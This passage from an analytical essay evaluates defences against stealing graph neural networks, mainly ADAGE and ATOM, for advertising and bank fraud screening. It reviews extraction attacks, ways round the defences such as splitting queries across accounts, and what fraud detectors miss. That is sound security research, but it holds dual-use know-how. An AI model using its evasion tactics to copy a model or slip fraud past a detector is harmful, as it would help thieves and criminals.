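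ADAGE reports only accuracy for honest customers. Its results on ACM show that Xu and colleagues preserved the information needed to choose among three classes, but not that they preserved the order of similar users. At a breadth of 0.2, the noise is so weak that the order probably survived, but at 0.3 an advertiser could lose much of the ranking while accuracy changes only slightly.

### Selling audiences or agreeing on a scope

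A defender of ADAGE can reply that an owner doesn't have to sell embeddings to advertisers. The owner can search its own network with undistorted embeddings and sell the resulting audience, as Facebook does. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) gives an example from Snapchat, where a model estimates how much seeing an ad raises each user's chance of responding. Advertisers can use their own version of this score through targeted audiences.

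This arrangement suits a national retailer. The search can cover the whole population without penalty, and noise never affects the ranking. The owner should keep the members' names hidden, because a list of who is in an audience and who isn't amounts to a set of labels, and Podhajski and colleagues needed only 100 labels for their attack. The main drawback is for customers with their own data, such as an agency that wants to combine users' embeddings with purchase records. They can't build their own models from an audience number, and they have to trust the owner's idea of similarity.

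The owner could agree in advance on an expected scope with customers who need embeddings. Xu and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to combine query breadth with explicit models of how different users behave. The sports club's agency might register ten communities as its expected scope, and ADAGE would count only queries outside them. A few club members outside those communities would then do little harm, and the agency's breadth wouldn't grow as it looked up more people within them.

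Agreeing on a scope helps less with a national retailer, whose normal queries span the entire graph. If the owner permits that scope, ADAGE no longer limits what the retailer can copy, and the owner has to rely on identity checks, contracts and price. If the owner refuses, the retailer's ranking becomes useless after a few hundred lookups.

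## Are fraud queries narrow? Reading local behaviour in transaction graphs

Xu and colleagues expect fraud teams to stay within one region of the transaction graph. This is plausible for investigations, where an analyst following one ring of accounts may need answers about only a small part of the graph. It is probably wrong for routine screening, where a bank scores every payment and so needs answers about nearly all of the graph. Most recent fraud systems at banks and payment companies do routine screening.

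Fraud teams can also tolerate few wrong labels. Because fraud is rare, swapping even one label in 400 can add hundreds of false alarms while barely changing accuracy.

### What a transaction graph shows

Fraud teams use graphs of accounts joined by payments, and also graphs in which each payment or login is a node and an edge joins any two that share a device or internet address. Both contain signs of fraud that don't appear in any single record. For example, twenty accounts in different names may all use the same phone, or stolen money may pass through a chain of accounts within minutes, before the victim notices.

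Money laundering also forms recognisable patterns in transaction graphs. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) lists fan-out, in which one account pays many others, and cycles, in which money passes through several accounts and returns to the first. In a gather-scatter pattern, many accounts pay into one, which then pays out to many. Each transfer may look harmless, so a program that checks transfers one at a time will miss the pattern.

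A GNN can miss part of a pattern too. If account A pays B, B pays C and C pays D within an hour, a two-layer model's output for A includes no information about D. Simple averaging also discards the order and timing of the payments, so the designer has to add them, for example by attaching a time to each edge.

### Choosing which neighbours to trust

Fraudsters can hide by linking themselves to honest accounts. Take an account with a suspicion score of 0.9 that trades with two accomplices, also at 0.9, and makes small purchases from seven honest accounts at 0.1. One layer of averaging gives:

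(3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.34

Seven cheap links have made the account look fairly ordinary. CARE-GNN, which Xu and colleagues cite as their example of fraud detection from local behaviour, tries to prevent this. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*. The model selects which neighbours to trust before it averages them:

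1. A small classifier, trained on known cases, estimates from each node's own features how likely the node is to be fraudulent.
2. The model compares a node's estimate with those of its neighbours and ranks the neighbours by how close they are.
3. It keeps the closest neighbours and ignores the rest. The share it keeps starts at half, and training adjusts this in steps of 0.02, separately for each type of link.
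4. It averages the neighbours it has kept and combines the results across the types of link.

In the example, keeping only the two closest neighbours brings the average back to 0.9. This depends on the classifier telling accomplices from honest accounts by their features, which fraudsters also disguise.

Dou and colleagues measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen honest case. On Yelp reviews, CARE-GNN reached 75.7%, while a standard GCN reached 52.5%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On a graph of Amazon reviewers, the figures were 89.7% and 74.3%.

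Neither dataset contains payments. The Amazon labels are also only a rough substitute for real fraud, because the researchers counted a reviewer as fraudulent if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". CARE-GNN shows that a fraud model can make good use of a node's surroundings, but it gives little evidence of how banks query such a model.

### Recent detectors at payment companies and banks

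Newer models outperform CARE-GNN. *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service with billions of users. Fraudsters there build up ordinary transaction histories and commit fraud only occasionally. By the researchers' measure, they are 83.2% similar to honest users, compared with 41.8% for fraudsters in the Amazon data.

Grad shuffles users at random into groups of 32, which breaks up the links that fraudsters have chosen. It then generates new links between users who seem alike, and the detector uses these along with the original links. The table gives AUC in percent. The simple neural network uses each node's features but ignores the graph.

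| Model | Amazon | Yelp | WeChat Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 97.04 | 82.42 | 83.45 |
| GCN | 85.32 | 60.34 | 76.02 |
| CARE-GNN | 88.48 | 77.96 | ran out of memory |
| Grad | 97.89 | 99.08 | 94.33 |

On all three datasets, the GCN did worse than the network with no graph, probably because it averages fraudsters with their many honest neighbours. CARE-GNN did better than the GCN on the two review datasets but still worse than the network with no graph. In a live test at WeChat Pay, Grad reached an AUC of 93.31%, against 80.30% for the better of two graph models already in use.

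At the US bank Capital One, a much simpler GNN also helped. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Byron and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of more than 100 million online sessions in which someone attempted a risky action, such as a transfer. An edge runs from an earlier session to a later one if both used the same account, device or internet address.

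The model also receives the outcomes of earlier linked sessions, if the bank knew them by then. If eight linked sessions have known outcomes and two were fraudulent, the new session gets a linked fraud rate of 0.25. The bank's existing model, which scores each session separately, had an AUC of 79.83%. The GNN raised this to 82.27%, and adding the known outcomes raised it to 84.46%. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also report that customer friction, such as extra identity checks, fell by more than half.

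Using the graph doesn't always improve detection. On the Elliptic Bitcoin data, Maganti found that a random forest using only each transaction's own features reached an F1 score of 0.821, higher than any graph model in the study. A GNN is therefore worth buying or extracting only where it beats simpler models on the customer's kind of data.

### Why fraud may not fit tidy communities

Louvain groups nodes by how densely they are linked, not by whether they are fraudulent. In a citation graph, linked nodes usually share a class, because papers mostly cite others in the same field. Three of the six graphs in the ADAGE experiments (Pubmed, Coauthor and Amazon) also appear in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, who class all three as graphs in which neighbours tend to be alike.

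In fraud graphs, linked nodes often have different labels. Dou and colleagues linked Yelp reviews that gave the same product the same star rating, and found that only 5% of a fraudulent review's neighbours were also fraudulent. Random links would have given about 14.5%, the share of all reviews that were fraudulent. Links between reviews by the same user were the exception, with labels matching 90% of the time. Payment graphs may show a similar contrast, with shared devices linking fraudsters to each other and payments linking them to victims and shops.

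An analyst investigating a ring may therefore have to look up many honest accounts. If a ring has ten members and each trades with nine honest accounts, the analyst makes 100 lookups. If the 100 accounts belong to five of 300 communities, ADAGE swaps fewer than one answer in 10,000. But fraudsters who contact victims at random may have trading partners all over the graph. By the same calculation as for a retailer's scattered customers, 100 lookups would then reach about 85 communities, and the probability of a swap would be about 1.3%.

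The analyst could probably tolerate that. But a second ring of the same kind would bring the total to about 146 communities and the probability of a swap to about 43%, so ADAGE might spoil the analyst's second case.

ADAGE's use of embeddings adds to the uncertainty. When a community contains both fraudsters and honest accounts, its centre mostly reflects the honest accounts. A good model separates the fraudsters' embeddings from those of the honest accounts, so ADAGE may count a fraudster towards an unrelated community.

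This could help the analyst if members of many rings count towards the same few communities, but it could hurt if a fraudster's trading partners count towards other communities.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning*, give another reason to doubt tidy divisions. Their graph links users of Weixin Pay (WeChat Pay's name in China) to risk events such as suspicious cash-outs. It has billions of nodes and edges, so they have to split it across machines.

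They warn that cutting the graph into parts breaks the chains of evidence that reveal fraud, especially chains that run through users with few connections. Their method therefore copies some of these users into more than one part. They first divide the graph at random. Louvain would cut fewer links, but it also puts each account in only one community.

Noise in embeddings could also do more harm here than in the ADAGE experiments. If fraudsters differ only slightly from honest users, moderate noise might hide the difference while barely affecting easier tasks.

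Zhao and colleagues found that graph models are harder to copy when neighbouring nodes are unlike each other, which may help the owner. On RomanEmpire, the strongest attacks that used real data reached a fidelity of 77%, compared with more than 90% on most graphs. A fraud model might therefore need less distortion than a citation model, although a 77% match could still help a criminal find blind spots.

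### Following one ring or scoring every payment

According to Yang and colleagues, WeChat Pay first checks every user against blacklists and fraud rules and blocks anyone who matches. The model then scores all the remaining users, and experts examine those it rates as high-risk. The experts' work is narrow, but they rely on the model's broad scoring to know which users to examine.

Other systems are just as broad. Capital One's model produces a score for every session that involves a risky action. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a system that finds useful graph features for fraud models. Experts choose which accounts or other nodes it starts from, but it handles millions of them a day. In one use, the features it found were ten times as effective as earlier methods at uncovering hidden fraud groups.

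Finding even a single ring can require a search of the whole graph. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) reports a search for laundering groups across an entire graph of 48.95 million Alipay accounts, with results that cover a tiny part of it. Of 100 groups it found, 59 were laundering groups in which more than half the accounts were known to be illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and two were not laundering groups.

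Like the social networks that run their own advertising models, WeChat Pay and Capital One have no reason to distort the answers they get from their own models. A smaller bank with too little fraud data to train a good model is a more likely customer for an outside service. It would probably want a score for every payment before it goes through, since its analysts can't investigate fraud that nobody has noticed. A supplier could also sell a lookup tool for investigators, and ADAGE suits that product better.

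ADAGE would fail almost immediately for a bank that screens every payment. If payments fell at random into 300 communities of equal size, the bank would reach a breadth of 0.4 after about 153 payments and would cover every community after about 1,900. A bank with 100,000 payments a day would send that many in under half an hour. ADAGE would then attempt a swap on nearly every answer. With two classes, about half of the swaps change the label, so the bank would get labels no better than random guesses.

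Communities of uneven size would delay this but not prevent it. Filtering the payments first wouldn't help much either. If the bank sent only the most suspicious 1%, that would still be 1,000 payments a day. If they were scattered, they would reach about 289 of the 300 communities.

The supplier could give the bank two accounts, one for screening and one for investigations, and apply ADAGE only to the second. Investigators would still get accurate answers even though the bank's screening covers the whole graph. However, ADAGE would not protect the screening account, which would provide far more answers than someone would need to copy the model. For that account, the supplier would have to rely on contracts and identity checks, which are more credible with a regulated bank than with an anonymous customer.

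### What a few wrong labels do to a rare event

Two measures describe a fraud detector better than accuracy does. Precision is the share of alerts that are really fraud, and recall is the share of frauds that the detector catches:

precision = frauds caught / all alerts

recall = frauds caught / all frauds

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. The detector catches 800 of them and raises 800 false alarms, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 80%. It correctly labels 800 fraudulent and 98,200 legitimate payments, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A detector that labelled every payment legitimate would have the same accuracy but catch no fraud.

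Now suppose a defence flips some of the labels at random, and every flip changes the label to the other class. The table uses ADAGE's swap probabilities at breadths of 0.2 and 0.4.

| | No flips | 0.25% flipped | 11.9% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 799 | 729 |
| False alarms | 800 | 1,044 | 12,391 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Precision | 50% | 43% | 6% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 73% |

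At the lower rate, accuracy falls by about a quarter of a point but precision falls by about seven points. The flips hide two of the frauds the detector had caught, but turn about 246 correctly labelled legitimate payments into false alarms. Legitimate payments outnumber frauds 99 to one, so nearly all the flips affect legitimate payments.

At the higher rate, the bank's alerts rise from 1,600 to about 13,100, and 94% of them are false, even though an accuracy of 87% might look respectable in a research paper. An analyst who can check 100 alerts a day would need 131 days to get through them instead of 16. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* reports that false alarms from older, rule-based systems already overwhelm compliance teams, and a defence this strong could cause the same problem again.

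If only half of ADAGE's swaps changed the label, precision would be about 46% at a breadth of 0.2 and 10% at 0.4, so the service would still be nearly useless at the higher breadth.

The same flip rate does more harm when fraud is rarer. Yang and colleagues report a fraud rate of about 0.33% in their WeChat Pay data. At that rate, 100,000 payments would include 330 frauds, and a detector with the same precision and recall would catch 264 of them and raise 264 false alarms. Flipping 0.25% of its labels would lower its precision from 50% to 34%.

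Raising the alert threshold wouldn't remove these errors, because a swap can move the payments that the model scored as safest to the top of the analyst's list.

### Why fraud teams need more than a label

A model's owner might return only "fraudulent" or "legitimate" and withhold the probabilities, which would keep the labels as accurate as the model can make them. But this doesn't reliably stop someone from copying the model, and fraud teams would lose information they use every day.

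Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues set the threshold on their risk score to match how much friction the bank is willing to impose on its customers. If the supplier returns only labels, it chooses the threshold for every bank. A bank that gets 1,600 alerts but can check only 500 then has the same problem as an advertiser with a limited budget. At a precision of 50%, checking 500 alerts at random will find only about 250 frauds.

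Scores also let a bank weigh the risk of fraud against the amount at stake. A 20% chance of fraud on a $50,000 payment is an expected loss of $10,000, while a 90% chance on a $100 payment is an expected loss of only $90. Labels might mark only the small payment as fraudulent, although the bank has much more reason to check the large one.

Analysts also need reasons for an alert. An explanation might show that a payment scored highly because the sender shares a phone with three accounts the bank has already closed. The analyst can check that quickly and dismiss the alert if the phone belongs to a family. Without the explanation, the analyst has to search the account's whole neighbourhood, which takes longer. If the search goes through the same service, it also raises the bank's query breadth.

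### How explanations help copiers

Explanations also help attackers steal models. In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked models that return a prediction for a whole graph and a score for how much each node contributed to that prediction. Their method, EGSteal, uses these scores in two ways.

The attack trains the surrogate to match both the target's predictions and its ranking of nodes by importance. It can also turn a single answer into several training examples without sending more queries. If the explanation shows that some nodes hardly matter, the attacker can remove them or change their links and assume that the prediction would stay the same.

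On NCI1, a dataset of molecules, EGSteal's copy reached a fidelity of 87.8%, compared with 80.4% for the best of six other attacks. It also reproduced the target's reasoning more closely. The correlation between the copy's and the target's rankings of the nodes, where 1 means identical order, was 0.42 for EGSteal and 0.19 for the best of the other attacks.

The advantage was less clear on two datasets in which one class is much rarer than the other, as in fraud detection. On a set of molecules tested against HIV, EGSteal's fidelity was 95.5%, below the best rival's 97.6%. But the rival's fidelity was the same in every run, which suggests that it may have learned to always predict the more common class. EGSteal's AUC of 66.0% was the highest of all the attacks but far below the target's 78.9%.

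Ma and colleagues tested only molecules, so it is unknown how large the risk is for a fraud model. It may be greater, because a criminal could use an explanation directly, without copying the model. For example, someone who learns that a shared phone caused an alert can buy another phone.

Withholding explanations would help protect the model but make the analysts' work harder. An owner could compromise by explaining only the alerts, which in the example above are 1,600 of the 100,000 answers. This would meet most of the analysts' needs and reduce what a thief learns from ordinary queries, though not from queries that the thief has made to look suspicious.

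An owner who combines explanations with ADAGE would have to distort the explanations too. If ADAGE changed a label to "legitimate" but the explanation still pointed to three closed accounts on the same phone, a customer could see that the label was probably wrong. That would help an honest analyst, but a thief could also use it to correct their training data.

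## Does theft need broad queries, and can thieves pass as customers?

Distorting answers more for customers who query more widely can work even if some honest customers query widely, as long as thieves have to query more widely than those customers. A thief who wants to copy a whole model seems to need varied queries, but so few that they can look like an ordinary customer's. Thieves can also split their queries among several accounts. Preventing this depends mainly on identity checks, which also burden honest customers.

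### Copying from varied and from similar nodes

ADAGE is based on an experiment with the ACM graph of papers. Xu and colleagues copied the same models twice, once using answers about randomly chosen nodes and once using answers about nodes from the same communities. For all three kinds of output, the copies made from random nodes had higher accuracy and fidelity. This makes sense, because a surrogate trained on only one part of the graph has to extrapolate to the rest.

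The experiment shows that varied queries help a thief, but not how much variety a good copy needs. It also tests each copy on the whole graph, which is appropriate for a thief who plans to sell a rival service. A criminal who wants to get payments past a fraud detector may only need a copy that works for accounts like their own. Such a thief could query only a few communities and receive nearly exact answers. Xu and colleagues aim to protect the model's full functionality, so they don't address this kind of theft.

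### A thief who knows the communities

Xu and colleagues also tested thieves who knew about ADAGE and tried to keep their queries narrow. The best-informed thief knew exactly how the owner had divided the training graph into communities. With a GAT model returning embeddings on ACM, an ordinary thief's copy reached 87.26% accuracy without ADAGE and 31.96% against it. The best-informed thief's copy reached 55.17% against ADAGE, so knowing the communities recovered about 42% of the accuracy that ADAGE had removed.

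Real thieves are unlikely to know this much, because they would need the owner's training graph. The defence also worsened the copies made by thieves who had to estimate the communities from their own graph.

The result probably supports the claim that copying a whole model takes varied queries. The thief sent 226 queries from a graph of about 907 papers, which has about three papers for each of its 300 communities. If the queries filled one community after another, they would reach about 75 communities, a query breadth (τ) of 0.25. ADAGE's noise would then have a standard deviation of only 0.006, and even fixed noise of 0.05 lowered the accuracy of copies by only one or two points. Most of the remaining 32-point gap would therefore come from the similarity of the queries, not the noise. This calculation assumes that communities are equal in size and that ADAGE assigns each paper to the community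 the thief expected.

Thieves also gained almost nothing by sending each query up to 200 times, or about 45,000 queries in total, to average out the distortion. Even with 2,000 repeats, the copy trained on embeddings was about 14% less accurate than one made without the defence.

### Good copies from few queries

The most serious objection to ADAGE's approach is that a thief may finish copying the model before the distortion becomes strong. Podhajski and colleagues copied GraphSAGE models using 100 queries that returned only labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

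| Graph | Target | Copy from random queries | Copy from queries chosen for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8 | 76.9 | 82.5 |
| CS (researchers) | 93.9 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| Physics (researchers) | 96.0 | 86.0 | 91.2 |
| Photo (co-purchases) | 93.0 | 85.0 | 86.8 |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 72.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 |

These queries were few but not local. Choosing varied queries instead of random ones raised accuracy by two to six points, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' experiment. But 100 queries, however varied, can reach at most 100 communities.

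Xu and colleagues call the Physics graph Coauthor and use 300 communities for it. There, the thief's breadth would be at most 0.33, and even the last answer would have only a 3.4% chance of a swap. ADAGE would attempt about half a swap on average over all 100 answers. Podhajski and colleagues report that their attack still outperformed its rivals when the owner swapped 10% of the labels.

ADAGE would do better on Photo, which Xu and colleagues call Amazon and divide into 150 communities. It would attempt about 25 swaps if every query reached a different community, and about eight if the queries were random. An owner could get similar protection on other graphs by using fewer communities, but honest customers would then reach a high breadth sooner. Even with 300 communities, an advertising agency that looks up 100 scattered customers reaches almost as many communities as a thief who sends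 100 varied queries, so ADAGE can do little to penalize the thief without also penalizing the agency.

Copies made with very few queries were weaker. With ten queries, a GIN copy reached 57.7% on Cora (the target reached 83.3%), 65.6% on Citeseer (target 72.1%) and 69.9% on Pubmed (target 80.0%).

*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) presents another attack that uses only labels. The thief can access at most 5% of the target's graph and doesn't know the target's design. The table gives the range, in percent, across four target designs.

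| Graph | Queries | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 135 | 80–87 | 67–77 | 74–76 |
| PubMed | 985 | 84–86 | 83–84 | 92–94 |
| Computer (co-purchases) | 687 | 89–90 | 71–84 | 73–89 |
| Physics | 1,724 | 95–97 | 95–96 | 95–98 |

Dagger's queries also appear scattered. Song and colleagues report that many of the queried nodes had no links to one another, especially on sparse graphs. A random sample would produce the same pattern, since a paper in Cora has about four neighbours and a 5% sample would include only 0.2 of them on average. Queries from a single community would have many more links between them.

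On Physics, 1,724 scattered queries would reach almost all of the 300 communities, so ADAGE would distort most of the answers. But it would return about the first 150 with little distortion, and the thief would keep those. Song and colleagues found that even 1% of the nodes, about 345 on Physics, was enough for a competitive copy. Neither team tested its attack against ADAGE, so the quality of a copy made from the early answers is unknown.

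Song and colleagues tested Dagger against PRADA, the defence that looks for suspicious distances between queries. PRADA eventually corrupted some labels, but most copies were about as accurate as before. The largest loss was on Cora, where the accuracy of a copied GraphSAGE model fell from 76.5% to 69.1%. Song and colleagues suggest that PRADA reacted too late, after the thief had already collected enough correct labels.

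They also claim that Dagger bypasses a watermark, but their results show only that copies of a watermarked model are accurate, not that the copies lack the watermark.

### Where small copies fail

A copy can have high overall fidelity and still reproduce the hardest cases poorly. Song and colleagues found that Dagger's copies agreed with the target on only 31% to 62% of the nodes for which the target's top two probabilities differed by less than 0.2. This makes the copies less useful to a criminal looking for the exact point at which a payment becomes suspicious.

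Rare classes are also hard to copy. In one test on Cora, the target's answers to the thief included only six of the seven classes. Song and colleagues call such gaps a fundamental limitation of their attack.

This limitation could matter a great deal for fraud models. If 0.33% of accounts are fraudulent, as in the WeChat Pay data, there is a 72% chance that 100 randomly chosen accounts include no fraud. Even 1,724 accounts would include only about six frauds. A thief without examples of fraud might therefore need thousands of queries, which would give ADAGE time to respond. But criminals may not have this problem, because they already know of their own fraudulent accounts. Neither attack was tried on fraud data.

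### Dividing queries among several accounts

ADAGE measures breadth separately for each account. On ACM, 226 label queries to 226 different communities trigger about 77 swaps when one account sends them all, but only two or three when two accounts each send half.

Xu and colleagues propose that services returning embeddings or projections give each account a differently transformed version of the outputs. One transformation shuffles the order of the numbers in each embedding. Another, an affine transformation, stretches, rotates and shifts the embeddings. An honest customer can still build a model on the transformed embeddings, but a thief can't simply pool outputs from different accounts.

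The next table shows how well this worked for a GAT model on ACM that returned embeddings.

| Accounts | Accuracy of the copy (%) | Computing time to combine accounts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.96 | none |
| 2 | 53.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 59.47 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 66.84 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 70.71 | 6.15 |

Accuracy rose by 17 points between 2 and 20 accounts, although Xu and colleagues describe the improvement from extra accounts as marginal. With 20 accounts, the thief recovered about 70% of the accuracy that ADAGE had removed. Thieves with several accounts also needed answers about 80% of the nodes in their graph, compared with 25% in the single-account test, so they would pay for more queries.

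Xu and colleagues argue that this theft is pointless because it takes too much computing time. Combining two accounts takes 162 times as much computing time as training the model from scratch, and combining 20 takes 1,107 times as much. These ratios imply that the original model trains in about 20 seconds. Combining 20 accounts takes about six hours, which is far longer than that but far shorter than the weeks a large commercial model might take to train. Training from scratch also requires labelled data, which the thief may not have.

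The transformations also make embeddings less useful to honest customers. Xu and colleagues say that accuracy falls by less than 3%, but their results include a drop of 4.2 points for a GIN model with the affine transformation. They measured only classification accuracy, and stretching embeddings can also change which users are most alike. Suppose one user is 3 units from an advertiser's typical customer along the first coordinate, and another is 2 units away along the second. Doubling the second coordinate puts the second user 4 units away, so the advertiser would wrongly prefer the first. Shuffling doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves all distances unchanged.

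The transformations don't protect labels or class probabilities, because these have to mean the same thing for every customer. For these, Xu and colleagues suggest charging more for queries that reveal more about the model, but they don't test this. The attacks by Podhajski and colleagues and by Song and colleagues both use labels. ADAGE borrows its transformations from B4B, the defence for image encoders. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that defeats B4B and produces a copy almost as good as the original.

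### What identity checks ask of honest customers

Xu and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could stop thieves from opening many accounts by confirming that each customer has only one. This assumes the third party can recognise when two accounts serve the same person. Checking a passport can catch someone who registers twice, but not someone who pays other people to register. A company can also buy access through its subsidiaries, each of which is a real legal entity.

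Xu and colleagues don't estimate how much such checks would burden honest customers. A bank is used to proving its identity, so it might face only some paperwork and a short wait, but a small advertising agency that wants to try the service for an afternoon might go elsewhere. Customers also have to trust another organisation with their documents.

Limiting each customer to one account would also raise the breadth of large customers. Suppose an agency has ten clients, and each client's queries reach a different 20 of the 300 communities. If each client had a separate account, the breadth of each account would be 0.07 and swaps would be extremely rare, but if the whole agency shared one account, its breadth would be 0.67 and ADAGE would attempt to swap 97% of labels. The owner would have to let honest organisations hold several accounts while preventing thieves from doing the same.

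Xu and colleagues also suggest requiring more computing work as the number of accounts grows, which avoids identity checks but burdens honest customers too.

### Detecting theft from the order of queries

Instead of measuring breadth, an owner can look for patterns in the order of a customer's queries. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ATOM*, present a detector for services in which customers ask about nodes in the owner's graph. After each query, ATOM does the following:

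1. It averages the embeddings of the queried node and its neighbours, and scales the result according to how well connected the node is.
2. It subtracts the result for the previous query, to measure how the customer's queries are changing.
3. It passes both results to a recurrent neural network, a model that keeps a running summary of a sequence.
4. It labels the customer as an attacker or a legitimate user, and can change this label after the next query.

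ATOM is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct labels and penalises wrong ones. The penalty is larger for missing an attacker than for flagging an honest customer, so the training favours catching attackers over avoiding false alarms.

The next table gives ATOM's F1 score after it has processed part or all of each sequence, and its final recall, in percent. The last column shows the share of flagged users who weren't attackers, calculated from the F1 score and recall because Cheng and colleagues don't report a rate of false alarms.

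| Graph | F1 after a quarter | F1 after half | F1 after all | Final recall | Flagged users who weren't attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 34.9 | 49.8 | 81.5 | 90.9 | 26 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 28.1 | 49.2 | 89.7 | 96.2 | 16 |
| Cora (citations) | 27.1 | 45.3 | 86.9 | 93.7 | 19 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 34.6 | 40.3 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 27 |
| PubMed (citations) | 25.5 | 35.5 | 83.2 | 92.4 | 24 |

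ATOM catches most attackers by the end of a query sequence, but by then they have all the answers. Halfway through, its F1 score is below 50% on every graph. If half the users in the test were attackers, flagging everyone would give an F1 score of 67%.

Cheng and colleagues used simulated attacks to generate every query sequence in these tests, including those of the supposedly legitimate users. They generally labelled a sequence as an attack if it was long and its copy had a fidelity above 65%, and as legitimate if it was short or its copy had a fidelity below 20%. ATOM therefore learned to tell long, successful thefts from short or unsuccessful ones. A thief who made a good copy from a few queries could count as legitimate, and an honest bank that sends thousands of queries might look like an attacker.

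In the theory behind ATOM, Cheng and colleagues assume that legitimate users try to cover the graph efficiently, while attackers keep their coverage low to avoid detection and concentrate on important nodes. Xu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that customers query a narrow part of the graph and thieves spread their queries out. Neither team has records of real customers, so their experiments can't show which assumption is more accurate.

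ATOM also judges each account separately. Cheng and colleagues leave thieves who coordinate several accounts to future work.

### When a detector flags an honest customer

False alarms would probably make up a much larger share of flags in a real service than in these tests, because few customers are thieves. If the Cora test had equal numbers of attackers and legitimate users, ATOM wrongly flagged about 22% of the legitimate ones. Suppose 10 of a service's 1,000 customers are thieves. At the same rates, ATOM would flag about nine thieves and 218 honest customers, so 96% of the flagged customers would be honest.

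Cheng and colleagues don't say what should happen to a flagged customer, so the owner has to decide. Blocking the account would stop a thief, but it could leave a wrongly flagged bank unable to score payments until someone restored its access. As with GraphRP, secretly distorting the answers could be worse.

A person could instead review each flagged account while the service keeps returning accurate answers. The owner would need to explain the flag and let the customer respond, for example by showing that a sudden change in queries came from a new fraud investigation. This would protect honest customers best, but a thief who needs only 100 answers could finish before the review ends.

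## How to measure the utility a defence takes away

Most researchers who report that a defence does little harm have measured average accuracy on benchmark data. For example, Wen and colleagues tested GraphRP on collections of molecules and proteins, and Xu and colleagues tested ADAGE on randomly chosen communities. *MISLEADER* (2025), which presents another defence, defines utility as the defended model's average agreement with the original model on the owner's training data. Models tend to be most confident on their training data, so a defence will probably change fewer answers there than on the queries customers pay for.

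An average can be correct and still mislead the owner. Suppose a service has 100 customers, and a defence costs 95 of them 0.2 points of accuracy and the other five 40 points. The average loss is:

(95 × 0.2 + 5 × 40) / 100 = 2.19

The average loss of about two points sounds acceptable because it combines 95 customers for whom almost nothing has changed with five for whom the service may be useless. Those five could be the customers with the broadest queries under ADAGE, or the ones with the most unusual graphs under GraphRP.

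### Uneven accuracy before any defence

GNNs are much less accurate for some nodes than for others, even when nobody distorts the answers. *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) grouped nodes by the share of their neighbours in the same class. In PubMed, a citation graph, this share is below a quarter for about 14% of papers. A GCN was 36.9 points less accurate on those papers than on the whole test set. In a larger citation graph, ogbn-arxiv, the gap was 52.0 points. A model that ignored the links had smaller gaps, of 21.1 and 27.0 points.

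Nodes with mostly unlike neighbours tended to be harder to predict, even in graphs where they were common. Retraining only a model's last layers often improved results for the rarer group but usually worsened them for other nodes. A fraudster who trades mainly with honest accounts has mostly unlike neighbours, so a fraud team may depend on the predictions a GNN most often gets wrong. The survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) adds that nodes with few links tend to get worse predictions than well-connected ones, which could affect a bank with many new accounts.

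A defence may do the most damage where the model is already weakest. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in image and language models by adding noise to the scores until a model kept 75% of its original accuracy. On a set of small photographs, the noise changed the label for 72.8% of the fifth of inputs whose top two scores had been closest, compared with 42.6% of all inputs. On a multiple-choice test for language models, the figures were 59.8% and 39.1%. If a GNN's hard nodes also have close scores, which seems likely, noise would mostly harm the customers who ask about them.

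### A weighted loss and a worst case

An owner can replace the plain average with a weighted loss:

L = Σ w_c × (M_c undefended − M_c defended)

Here c is a customer, or a community if the owner doesn't know who the customers will be. M_c is the measure for that customer's task, such as recall at k for an advertiser or precision for a fraud team. The weight w_c is the customer's share of queries or revenue, and the weights add to 1.

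In the example with 100 customers, suppose the five who lose 40 points are banks that provide 30% of the revenue. The loss weighted by revenue is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 40 = 12.14 points. If the same banks send 60% of the queries, the loss weighted by queries is 24.08 points. The defence and the answers are the same in both cases, so anyone who reports a weighted loss should also report the weights.

The owner needs a common scale to add up losses on different measures, because a point of recall may not be worth the same as a point of precision. The owner can divide the loss on each measure by its value without the defence, so that a fall in recall from 0.50 to 0.40 counts as a 20% loss, or estimate how much money each loss costs the customer.

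Weighting by revenue favours large customers, so L would barely change if a small credit union lost the whole service. The owner should therefore also report the loss suffered by the worst-served customer, which is 40 points in this example.

This second figure is sensitive to chance. Suppose the owner tests each of the 100 customers on 100 queries, and the model is right 90% of the time. If the owner uses different queries for the defended and undefended models, each customer's difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The unluckiest customer would appear to lose about 11 points even if the defence did nothing. Sending the same queries to both models avoids this problem.

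### Matched baselines

A fair test compares the defended and undefended models on the same nodes. In their main results, Xu and colleagues instead compare accuracy on a defended community with the undefended model's accuracy on the whole test graph. A separate comparison with fixed noise includes the undefended accuracy for the same community, so the table can show the loss for ACM calculated both ways, with accuracies in percent and losses in percentage points.

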